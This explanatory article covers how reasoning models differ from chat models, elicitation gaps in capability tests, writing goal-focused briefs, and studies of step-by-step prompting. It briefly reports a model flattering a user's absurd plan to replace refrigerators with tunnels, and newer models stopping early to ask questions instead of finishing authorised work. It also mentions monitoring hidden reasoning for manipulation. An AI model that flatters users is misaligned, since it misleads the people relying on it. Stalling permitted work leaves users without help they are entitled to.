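# Prompting reasoning models and measuring what they can do

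## How reasoning models differ from chat models

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. A chat model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, is a language model further trained to answer users' messages, and it starts its visible answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes out its working, which is often long and often hidden from the user, and then answers. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. OpenAI's o1, released as o1-preview in September 2024 and in full that December, was the first widely used reasoning model. The difference between the two kinds of model affects how people should write requests and, less obviously, what evaluators can conclude from a test score.

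### Why prompts that ask for steps helped chat models

A chat model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the request and whatever it has generated so far, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summed over all tokens j

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. When the temperature T is near zero, it nearly always draws the most probable token, so repeating the same prompt gives nearly the same text. Higher temperatures make the output vary more.

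A language model generates each token with one pass through the network, so it does about as much computation for the word "the" as for the last digit of a long multiplication. If a train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes, a chat model that gives the arrival time immediately has to reach 17:25 with almost no room for intermediate steps. If it first writes that two hours bring the train to 16:50, that line becomes part of the input for every later token. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to reason step by step in this way, either with a plain instruction or by showing it worked solutions.

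Few-shot prompting puts worked examples of the task in the prompt, while zero-shot prompting gives none. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, includes a prompt with three product reviews labelled Positive, Neutral and Negative, after which the model labels new ones. The model's weights (the numbers that training sets) don't change. The examples show the format and settle questions that the instructions leave open. For example, the review that calls the battery okay and the ear pads cheap is labelled Neutral, though another person might have chosen Negative.

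### What reinforcement learning changed

o1 works through problems step by step without being asked to. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison described the new models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick, which he traced to the May 2022 paper *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*.

In outline, training of this kind starts from problems whose answers a program can check. The model generates many chains of reasoning, the program checks their answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the chains that reached correct answers more probable. Nobody has to write model solutions, and the reinforced chains may look unlike anything a person would have put in a prompt. OpenAI has not disclosed how closely o1's training followed this outline. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the model,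 attributes the behaviour to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but does not describe the reward. OpenAI reported that the model learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was failing. Its accuracy on a mathematics exam rose with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more computation at the time of answering.

On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question competition for strong American high-school students, OpenAI reported scores of 9.3% for GPT-4o, 44.6% for o1-preview and 74.4% for o1, with one attempt per problem. (The announcement's running text gives 12% for GPT-4o.) On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, o1 scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o, 90.8% against 88.0%. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language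 tasks. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it ran o1 at the maximum setting for computation at answer time, a setting GPT-4o did not have. Part of the AIME gain therefore comes from differences in how much computation each model used per question, but the announcement does not show how large that part is.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a developer asks GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, for a short script that transposes a matrix. The request goes through the API, the interface that other programs use to call the model. The request contains the model's name, the instructions and question, and a few settings. Its text makes up the input tokens.

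The model then generates reasoning tokens, followed by answer tokens. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, the reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Recent models don't always follow this order. They can also produce visible text between stretches of reasoning, and can reason again after a tool, such as a web search, returns its result.

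OpenAI's API returns the answer and a count of the reasoning tokens but not the reasoning itself, though developers can request a summary. When OpenAI announced o1, it said it hoped to monitor the raw chain of thought for signs of problems such as manipulation of the user. It therefore did not want to train the chain to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show users an untrained chain. It also cited competitive advantage. Together AI, a company that hosts models, instead returns the reasoning as readable text in a field separate from the answer.

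OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output tokens, whether or not the reasoning is hidden. They also take up space in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. A reply on OpenAI's developer forum, under the title *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of a model that uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 300-token answer, which is billed as about 3,300 output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices of $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens. At those rates, the output in the example costs about 13 cents, including just over one cent for the visible answer. A 500-token question would add less than half a cent.

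Reasoning models also differ from chat models in their settings. OpenAI fixed the temperature of o1-preview, and the model did not accept a system prompt, the instruction an application's developer places before the user's messages to set a chat model's role and rules. OpenAI soon restored this kind of instruction under the name "developer messages". Its guide *Reasoning best practices*, from the o-series period, dates support for them to the o1 version of 17 December 2024. Control over temperature did not return with them. In documentation that covers GPT-5, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, lists temperature as unsupported on reasoning models, along with log-probabilities, which show how probable each token was.

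Many tests of chat models ran at temperature zero so that a second run would give the same result. If a model has no temperature setting, the evaluator has to run the test several times and average the results. Some multiple-choice tests compared the probabilities of the letters A to D instead of having the model write an answer, which is impossible if the API does not return those probabilities. In place of the old controls, the user has a setting for reasoning effort, which tells the model how much to reason before answering, and a cap on total output, which has to cover both the reasoning and the answer.

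### From two families of models to one setting

OpenAI at first sold reasoning models and chat models as separate products. It followed o1 with o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini, which it offered alongside GPT models such as GPT-4.1. *Reasoning best practices* calls the o-series "the planners" and the GPT models "the workhorses". In one of its diagrams, GPT-4o models sort out the details of a customer's order and the returns policy, and o3-mini decides whether to accept the return.

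The families then merged in stages. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, came in Instant, Thinking and Pro versions, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*. With GPT-5.5, a single model covered much of that range, and developers could turn its reasoning effort up, down or off. OpenAI's API rejects any request that sets the effort of the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, to "none", so no setting turns either into a chat model in the old sense, though both use fewer reasoning tokens on easy tasks. Together AI sorts the models it hosts into those that always reason, "hybrid" ones that can still run with reasoning off, and ones with adjustable effort.

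Names don't reliably distinguish reasoning models from chat models. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide contrasts "reasoning models" with "GPT models" and puts GPT-5.5 among the latter, while its guide to reasoning models calls GPT-5.5 a reasoning model. Anyone applying advice written for either kind should check whether their model generates reasoning tokens at the setting they are using.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI's current models are GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest work and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November but still recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026). Google, which already offered Gemini 4 Argon, released Gemini 4 Carbon the same month, according to International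 Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*. Most published experiments on prompting used older models.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Everything so far implies that a test score belongs to a model together with the conditions of the test. The prompt is one condition, and so are the reasoning effort, the tools, the limits on output and the number of attempts. Together they make up the protocol. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the ability it has, and the elicitation gap is a difference between two scores:

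elicitation gap = score under the best protocol the relevant users could apply − score under the protocol tested

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 problems, using the prompt and output limit from an earlier test of chat models, and the model solves 84 of them, or 42%. A second team raises the reasoning effort and the output limit and repairs a faulty tool. The same model now solves 126, or 63%. If no relevant user could do better than the second team, the first score understated what users can get from the model by 21 percentage points.

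The measured gap can be too small, because the best protocol found so far may not be the best possible one, and a third team might reach 67%. It can also be too large. With 200 problems, chance alone moves a score of 63% by three or four points either way, so a team that tries twenty protocols and reports the highest score has partly selected for luck.

A model's score also depends on who the "relevant users" are, because some can afford more attempts than others. OpenAI reported that the same o1 model scored 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a separately trained scoring function picked from 1,000 answers. A student who pays for single answers can expect about 74%. Only someone who can afford a thousand attempts per problem and has a scoring function of that quality would get the extra 19 points.

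Whether such points matter depends on how the score is used. Developers choose safeguards partly by what a model can do. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, and Astra was its first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI widened monitoring and tightened its filters in response. A test with a large elicitation gap could lead a developer to give a model the wrong rating.

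### How much the old methods were worth

The best-known attempt to measure these effects predates o1. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied "post-training enhancements", techniques applied to a model after its main training. Ten points on a mathematics test are not equivalent to ten points on a trivia test, so they converted each gain into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If a model trained with compute C and given an enhancement performs as well as an unenhanced model would with an estimated compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

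Google's PaLM came in sizes of 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (weights). Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times the compute to train. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asking the smaller model to write out its reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting) raised its score by more than switching to the larger model did. On this test, the prompting was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of about nine, or somewhat more.

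| Enhancement | Where measured | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running, against the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | over 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Few-shot prompting | PhysicalQA and COQA (question answering) | about 2 | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | GSM8K (school mathematics) | about 9 | up to 10 times |
| Toolformer (a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | factual, mathematical and date questions | over 20 | unchanged |
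| Toolformer | translation | about 1, meaning no gain | unchanged |
| LATS (a program that has the model try, test and revise its code) | HumanEval (programming) | over 10 | about 80 times |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and any extra training a method needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues concluded that a safety evaluation may have to allow for enhancements not yet invented. They suggested a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting below the level of capability thought dangerous.

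The individual estimates are less reliable than the general finding. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and instead used results from the papers that introduced the enhancements, whose authors may have chosen favorable benchmarks. Many of the estimates are also only lower bounds. A ratio can also be high because extra training compute does little for a particular task, which makes any other improvement look large by comparison. A gain of nine on school mathematics does not mean that a model is nine times better trained in general. When the same team repeated the exercise for chain-of-thought prompting with data from more recent models, the gains were smaller.

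That last result is a problem for anyone who reuses a test designed for an earlier generation of models. The prompting gains in the table come from models that answered immediately unless the prompt led them to do otherwise. A reasoning model already generates its own chain of thought, and OpenAI's advice for the o-series was that "think step by step" is unnecessary and can sometimes hurt. A limit of a few hundred tokens, which is ample for a chat model's answer, can also run out while a reasoning model is still working, leaving the evaluator with no answer to grade. If the old methods no longer work and settings that did not exist in 2023 now affect the score, evaluators need to know how badly an evaluation designed for chat models measures a reasoning model, and which parts of it to change.

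## Writing the request: goal, context and success criteria

The wording of the request is the simplest part of a protocol to change, and users easily carry over habits from chat models. In December 2024 Ben Hylak, a developer who had worked on Apple's VisionOS, subscribed to o1 pro, a version of o1 that OpenAI sold for $200 a month. After a day of trying, he decided that it was "garbage". He waited five minutes for each answer and got long, self-contradictory text, with unrequested architecture diagrams and lists of pros and cons. When he complained online, some people said they were amazed by how good the model was, and talking to them persuaded him that he had been using o1 like a chat model.

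*o1 isn't a chat model (and that's the point)* (Hylak and Wang, 2025) describes how Hylak began to treat o1 as a "report generator", which takes one long request and returns one finished piece of work. He advises users to write a brief that supplies ten times whatever amount of context seems like a lot and describes the desired output exactly, while saying little about how to produce it. With a chat model, people can start from a vague question and add facts as the replies show what is missing. Hylak found that o1 answered a vague question as it stood, without trying to get the missing context from him. Correcting it turn by turn was also slow, because each reply took five minutes. He came to use o1 every day, though he still rated it poor at writing in a particular voice and at building an entire app.

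### Instructions on method and facts about the task

OpenAI's advice for its o-series models looks like the opposite of Hylak's. In *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI tells developers to keep prompts simple and direct because the models do well with brief, clear instructions. According to The Decoder's *'Boomer prompts' don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*, the company also warned developers against "boomer prompts", a term that caused confusion because it could mean prompts with too much detail or just old techniques. OpenAI said that reasoning models do better with only high-level guidance, whereas GPT models often benefit from very precise instructions.

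One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for three compounds worth investigating for new antibiotics and the reasons for choosing them. By Hylak's standard, this is a lazy question because it doesn't specify the bacteria, the compounds the laboratory has already tried or the budget.

Separating instructions on method from facts about the task resolves most of the conflict. "Compare the two contracts clause by clause, then list the exceptions, then decide" is an instruction on method. A reasoning model has learned in training to find a method, and the user's may be worse than the one the model would have found. "The buyer has already agreed to the March deadline" is a fact, which the model can't work out by reasoning if the user leaves it out. OpenAI's call for simplicity is mainly about method. In the same guide, OpenAI tells developers to state constraints explicitly, such as a budget under $500,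 and to be very specific about what counts as a successful response. It also recommends delimiters, which are headings or tags that separate parts of a prompt, such as the instructions and a pasted document.

*Prompt Engineering for OpenAI's O1 and O3-mini Reasoning Models* (Agustinmantaras, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, recommends providing the necessary context and omitting the rest. The advice to omit the rest limits Hylak's "ten times the context", which is useful for people who underestimate how much they know that the model doesn't, but doesn't justify pasting in a whole shared drive.

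The sources still disagree about what a reasoning model does when facts are missing. OpenAI claimed that its o-series models would often ask clarifying questions before making uneducated guesses. Hylak reported that o1 didn't. Agustinmantaras thought o1 was more likely than GPT-4o to flag an ambiguity, but still told readers to resolve it themselves or have the model list its assumptions. None of them published a count of how often a model asked.

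### What changed by late 2026

In its later advice, OpenAI still prefers prompts that prescribe little method, but it says much more about defining success. Its *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 recommends "outcome-first" prompts, in which the developer states the expected outcome, the success criteria, the side effects the model is allowed to cause, the evidence it should rely on and the form of the answer. The developer leaves out the steps unless the exact path matters.

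In OpenAI's example of a customer-service prompt, the goal is to resolve the customer's issue from start to finish. To succeed, the model must base its decision on the available policy and account data, complete any permitted action before replying, and report what it did, what it would tell the customer and what is blocking progress. If evidence is missing, the model should request the smallest missing item. OpenAI contrasts this with a prompt that lists every step, such as inspecting A, inspecting B, comparing every field and thinking through every exception. OpenAI explains that older prompts spelled out the process because earlier models needed help staying on track, but with GPT-5.5 the same detail can make answers mechanical. It recommends reserving words such as "always" and "never" for true invariants, like safety rules, and adding a stopping condition, such as ending a search once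 the evidence supports an answer.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on explaining the purpose of a request. Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, compares the model to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how the organisation works. It suggests showing the prompt to a colleague with little background, since a prompt that confuses the colleague will confuse the model too. Anthropic also advises giving the reason for a rule. "Never use ellipses" works better with the explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them, because the model can generalise from the explanation. Numbered steps are still useful when their order or completeness matters. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* provides a template in which the user states the larger task, who it is for and what the output will let them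 do, and then makes the request.

Google's *Thinking prompting guide* for its Gemini thinking models similarly recommends starting with a simple prompt that describes the preferred outcome. Google's more general *Prompt design strategies* page still lists step-by-step tasks as one form a clear instruction can take.

A newer problem is that much of what a model reads doesn't come from the person making the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, combines the user's message with a system prompt, files of project instructions and "skills", reusable guides to particular jobs. Thariq Shihipar's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes requests in which one source told the model to leave documentation as appropriate and another told it not to add comments. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to reason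 about the conflict first. Anthropic cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models. The old prompt told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic replaced those rules with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

OpenAI found the same sensitivity in GPT-6 Astra. Its *Using GPT-6* strongly recommends checking skills and instruction files for anything that could affect the model's behaviour, because unclear or conflicting guidance may cause the model to stop early.

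The same guide reports a change relevant to Hylak's complaint. GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification "where earlier models would make assumptions", so it sometimes stops when the user expected it to continue. OpenAI therefore suggests telling it to finish whatever the user has already authorised before asking anything. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* offers a similar rule, that the model should make routine decisions itself and check with the user only when different readings of the request would lead to materially different work. OpenAI wrote its prompts for behaviour it observed in GPT-6 Astra, and both companies advise developers to test such prompts on the model they use.

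### One request, rewritten

Suppose the manager of a charity helpline asks a reasoning model, "How many people do we need on the phones on Saturdays?" A colleague who had worked there for a year could answer, but the model has to assume how many calls come in, how long each one lasts and what wait is acceptable. It also has to decide whether the manager means a typical hour or the busiest one.

Those assumptions determine the answer. Suppose the helpline gets 18 calls in an average Saturday hour, and each lasts 8 minutes. That makes 144 minutes of talking per hour, or 2.4 people's time, so the helpline needs three people. But the busiest hour brings 30 calls, and volunteers spend another 4 minutes writing up each one. That makes 360 minutes of work, enough to keep six people constantly busy. Because calls arrive unevenly, callers would soon be queuing with only six people. If the charity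 wants to answer 80% of calls within a minute, Erlang C, the standard queueing formula for call centres, gives nine people. The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and that nobody hangs up. All three calculations are correct, but it isn't clear from the manager's question which one she needs.

A brief could read:

> **Goal:** Recommend the fewest people we need on our helpline in each hour it is open on Saturdays. This is for our volunteer coordinator, who has to find any extra people by Thursday. **Context:** We are open from 10:00 to 16:00. The attached log lists every call from the last eight Saturdays. The average is 18 calls an hour, rising to 30 between 11:00 and 12:00. A call takes 8 minutes on average. The volunteer then spends 4 minutes writing it up and can't take another call during that time. **Constraints:** We want to answer at least 80% of calls within 60 seconds. We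 have eleven trained volunteers and can't train more this month. **Output:** A table with one row per hour, followed by no more than 150 words on how you got the numbers and what you assumed. **Success:** In every hour, the number you recommend meets the 80% target and one person fewer would miss it. If the log lacks something you need, name it and show how the answer would change.

The brief doesn't specify a method, so the model can choose Erlang C, a simulation or something else. The success test applies to any of them. The manager can check the busiest hour with an online calculator, which gives about 85% of calls answered within a minute with nine people and about 70% with eight. If the charity's funder required a particular formula, the manager should name it, because the method would then matter.

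Most of the added words give facts only the charity knows. The sentence about the coordinator gives the purpose and could lead a model to point out which hours will be hardest to fill. Delimiters would help if the manager pasted the log into the message instead of attaching it. For very long inputs, Anthropic recommends putting the documents before the question.

A user may not know enough to write such a brief. Someone who has never planned a rota, for example, may not realise that write-up time matters. One solution is to have the model find the gaps first. Anthropic suggests giving Claude Fable 5 a hard task and having it set the scope and ask clarifying questions before it carries out the work.

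### The evidence for writing briefs

Little of this advice is backed by a controlled comparison. Hylak changed the amount of context, the description of the output and his own expectations at the same time, and he reported impressions rather than scores. Readers who commented on his article in the newsletter Latent Space mostly agreed with him but described o1 in conflicting ways. One praised it for keeping its position when he disagreed with it. Another said o1 had congratulated him on a plan to replace home refrigerators with underground tunnels and offered to write the business plan.

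The companies have much more data than any user, but publish few results with their advice. The most informative case is Anthropic's cut to the Claude Code prompt. Shihipar reports "no measurable loss" on the company's coding evaluations, which is good evidence that much of the old prompt was unnecessary for the newer models. The result doesn't show that a shorter prompt improves the work. It also covers only coding, and he doesn't give the size or precision of the evaluations. Gains from wording alone may be modest, since a tailored prompt added little in the study of o1-preview on medical questions described under worked examples.

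In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a controlled test of giving the facts at the start. They split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards" that together contained the same information. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his hourly rate, then the target, and finally the melting. A model that answers just before the last message will calculate three hours, but the correct answer is five, because melting reduces Jay's net output to 12 an hour.

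A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It revealed at most one shard per turn and chose the one that best fitted the conversation, so a model that asked a good question could get the relevant fact. Nobody told the tested model that more information was coming. The tasks covered Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school mathematics, table captions and summaries of many documents, with 90 to 120 instructions for each. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran every instruction ten times in each condition, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. In a control condition, the model received all the shards in one message as a bulleted list, to check whether the rewording alone lowered performance.

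Average performance fell from 90% with the complete instruction to 65% when the same information arrived in pieces. (The paper's headline figure is an average drop of 39%, which must come from a different calculation, since a fall from 90 to 65 is 28%.) All 15 models did worse, even in conversations of only two turns. This happened even though the scoring favoured the longer conversations, in which a model could answer at every turn and keep its best score, while it had only one attempt at the complete instruction. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it after new facts had contradicted it.

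They divided the loss into two parts. For each instruction, "aptitude" is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly the model's performance on a good run, and "unreliability" is the 90th percentile minus the 10th. In the conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), aptitude fell by 15% and unreliability rose by 112%. How the loss is divided depends heavily on these definitions. Four of the six tasks are scored 100 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On those tasks, a model that succeeds in three of ten runs has an aptitude of 100, the same as a model that succeeds in eight. A large fall in the success rate on a problem can therefore count entirely as unreliability, even though a user who asks once is much more likely to get a wrong answer.

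Reasoning models had the same problem. The 15 models included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 as well as chat models such as GPT-4.1. Finisky's *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*, a summary of the work, notes that unreliability rose by about the same amount whatever a model's reasoning ability, and PromptHub's *Why LLMs Fail in Multi-Turn Conversations and How to Fix It* interprets the results the same way. This supports Hylak's account over OpenAI's claim about clarifying questions, at least for the models of early 2025. A likely reason is that the kind of reinforcement learning described earlier uses complete problems with checkable answers, so models are rewarded for answering and never for pointing out that a number is missing.

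If training is the cause, different training should help, and later work suggests that it does:

- *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way to train models to hold back until they have enough information, with their own answers to complete instructions as the guide to a correct final answer. It closed most of the gap across five models, although with only about 100 test instructions per task the exact share is uncertain.
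- Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, found losses of up to 65% and reduced them substantially by training models to keep a short running memory of the conversation. They trained only on sharded school mathematics, yet the improvement carried over to harder mathematics and to questions about long documents.
- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the necessary ability and that the failure lies in a mismatch between what the user means and what the model infers.

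OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra asks more questions than earlier models points the same way, but OpenAI gives no figures for it.

The conversations were simulations, and real users don't usually release one fact per message. Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse, because theirs always ended with enough information to solve the task and the simulated user never wandered off the subject. The experiment tests only one part of the advice on briefs, by comparing facts given together with the same facts given gradually. It doesn't compare a short prompt with one containing ten times the context, or goals with instructions on method. Still, it gives users a reason to collect what they know into one request, and probably to start a new conversation with a complete brief when an old one has gone wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer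 conversations, new study finds* reports that lowering the temperature made no meaningful difference, so doing that is unlikely to rescue the old conversation.

### Underspecified test items

A test item is also a request, and its author can leave out information as easily as the helpline manager did. If the correct answer in the key is nine but the item doesn't mention the 80% target, a model that answers six loses the mark because it didn't guess the target. The score then depends on lucky guesses as well as ability, and a stronger model may score no better on such items.

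Suppose 20 of the 200 items in a test have two equally plausible readings, and the answer key accepts only one. A model that can solve every item under either reading, and picks a reading at random, will score 95% on average. An equally able model that asks which reading is meant will score 90% if the test software counts a clarifying question as a wrong answer. The test therefore ranks the second model lower for behaviour that many users would prefer. This matters more for recent models if, as OpenAI reports, they ask more often.

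Incomplete requests are hard to spot, even for people looking for them. The benchmark in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) labels each point in a conversation by whether the user has provided enough information for an answer. Eight people audited the 504 conversations in the first version and found that the lists of essential facts systematically included details that only confirmed what a reader would have assumed anyway. The benchmark's makers corrected the labels and dropped 81 conversations.

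Anthropic's colleague check works for test items too. An evaluator can give each item to two competent people who didn't write it, and rewrite any item they interpret differently. The evaluator should also tell the model whether anyone will answer its questions. Anthropic found that much of the effect of its instruction against stopping early came from one sentence, which told Claude Fable 5.1 that the user wasn't watching in real time. Any such sentence is part of the protocol, as are any standing instructions in the scaffold, the program that runs the model during the test. To measure how a model handles missing information, the evaluator can leave items incomplete, but should then give the model credit for asking.

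Ordinary users write incomplete requests, so a test made of such requests can show what results those users will get, but it is a poor measure of what a skilled user could achieve. An evaluator who wants to know how much a model would help an expert with a dangerous task should write the brief that the expert would write.

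## Whether to ask for step-by-step reasoning

Most tests so far support OpenAI's view that telling a reasoning model to "think step by step" is unnecessary. The evidence that the phrase can hurt performance is patchier and comes from particular models and kinds of question.

The phrase is hard to test cleanly because it can carry three different instructions:

- *Reason before answering.* The model should do some working before it commits to an answer. Telling a model to take its time, which comes up again under worked examples, is a request of this kind.
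- *Follow this method.* The user chooses the steps, and the model carries them out.
- *Show your reasoning.* The answer should include an explanation that a person can read.

When a chat model writes an explanation before its answer, writing the explanation is also the computation that produces the answer. A reasoning model can reason without showing its reasoning, and it has usually reached an answer before it starts to write an explanation.

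### What the phrase did for chat models

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the old technique, chain-of-thought prompting. It reviews 4,642 papers from three conferences, 110 of which compared the technique with asking for the answer directly, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, it raised the average score only from 56.1 to 56.8 and used extra computation.

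"To CoT or not to CoT?" reports tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by as much as 66.9 points, but gave almost no gain on questions about common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

To find the reason, Sprague and colleagues had models turn each problem into a formal plan, which for mathematics was a Python program. The model then either answered immediately or worked through the plan step by step, or a separate program ran the plan. Working through the plan contributed more to the gain than having one, and running it as code usually worked better than having the model answer either way. The phrase therefore seems to have helped chat models mainly by giving them space to carry out calculations,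 and less by leading them to a better approach.

If "Let's think step by step" helps by getting a model to write out its working, it should add little for a model that already does so unprompted. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three small chat models on GSM8K. The phrase raised Llama-3.1-8B from 67.3% to 81.4%, but added only 2.3 points each for Mathstral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had more training in mathematical reasoning. In one problem, about the amount of water in a mixture of two drinks, Llama without the phrase answered "16 liters" before showing any working, then reached the correct figure of 15, but kept calculating and returned to 16.

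### The Wharton test of reasoning models

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of step-by-step prompting that includes reasoning models. The researchers tested five chat models and three reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked every question 25 times under each prompt. One prompt was "Think step by step." and another was "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." In a default condition, they added nothing to the question and also dropped their instruction on answer format.

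The table compares "think step by step" with "answer directly", in percentage points. The ranges for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro follow from Meincke and colleagues' ranking of the gains.

| Model | Kind | Average accuracy | Questions right in all 25 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | chat | +13.5 | significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | chat | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | chat | between +4.4 and +11.7 | no significant change |
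| Gemini 1.5 Pro | chat | between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | chat | +4.4 (not significant) | significant fall |
| o4-mini | reasoning | +3.1 | no notable change |
| o3-mini | reasoning | +2.9 | no notable change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | reasoning | −3.3 | −13.1 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made reasoning models take 20 to 80% longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds more per request. Chat models took 35 to 600% longer, which added 5 to 15 seconds. The share of questions that o4-mini got right in most of its trials rose by 5.6 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share it got right in at least 90% of trials fell by 7.1 points, and the share it got right in every trial fell by 13.1 points, or about 26 of the 198 questions.

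Asking for step-by-step reasoning can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less consistent. Suppose a test has one easy question and one hard one. Without the request, a model always gets the easy question right and gets the hard one right 20% of the time. With it, the model misses the easy question once in 50 tries but gets the hard one right half the time. Its average rises from 60% to 74%, but its chance of answering the easy question correctly 25 times in a row falls from 100% to 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. The change helps someone who asks many different questions once each but hurts someone whose product depends on the easy question. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest average gain in the study, but there were fewer questions that it got right in every trial.

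The table compares asking for step-by-step reasoning with "Answer directly", which tells the model not to think, so the 13.5-point gain for Gemini 2.0 Flash combines any benefit from the phrase with any harm from the ban. The ban probably accounts for a good part of the chat models' gains, because Meincke and colleagues found that many recent models do some step-by-step reasoning unless told otherwise, and that asking those models for it had little effect. The 3-point gains for o3-mini and o4-mini might also shrink or disappear if the comparison were with a plain question. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when asked to think step by step than when told not to think.

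### Results that point to larger benefits, or to harm

OpenAI and Google have since replaced all three reasoning models in the Wharton test, but a small experiment on a later model had a similar result. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested Grok-4.1, an xAI model whose reasoning developers can switch on or off. They gave it 39 problems of International Mathematical Olympiad difficulty at four temperatures, with and without "Solve this step by step." With reasoning on, the model gave 85 correct answers out of 156 with the phrase and 87 without it. Across both prompts, switching reasoning on raised the number of correct answers from 23 to 172 out of 312.

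Salah and Muneer conclude that the best prompt depends on the temperature. But the model answered each problem only once per setting, and the two prompts never differed by more than three problems, which could easily be chance. The automatic grader also missed enough correct answers to lower scores by 7 to 10 percentage points, more than the difference between the prompts. Salah and Muneer corrected these errors by checking every output by hand.

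Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) found large benefits in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, where they tested small open reasoning models, most of which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger model R1. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score from 42.3% to 75.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.7% to 92.0% on GSM8K.

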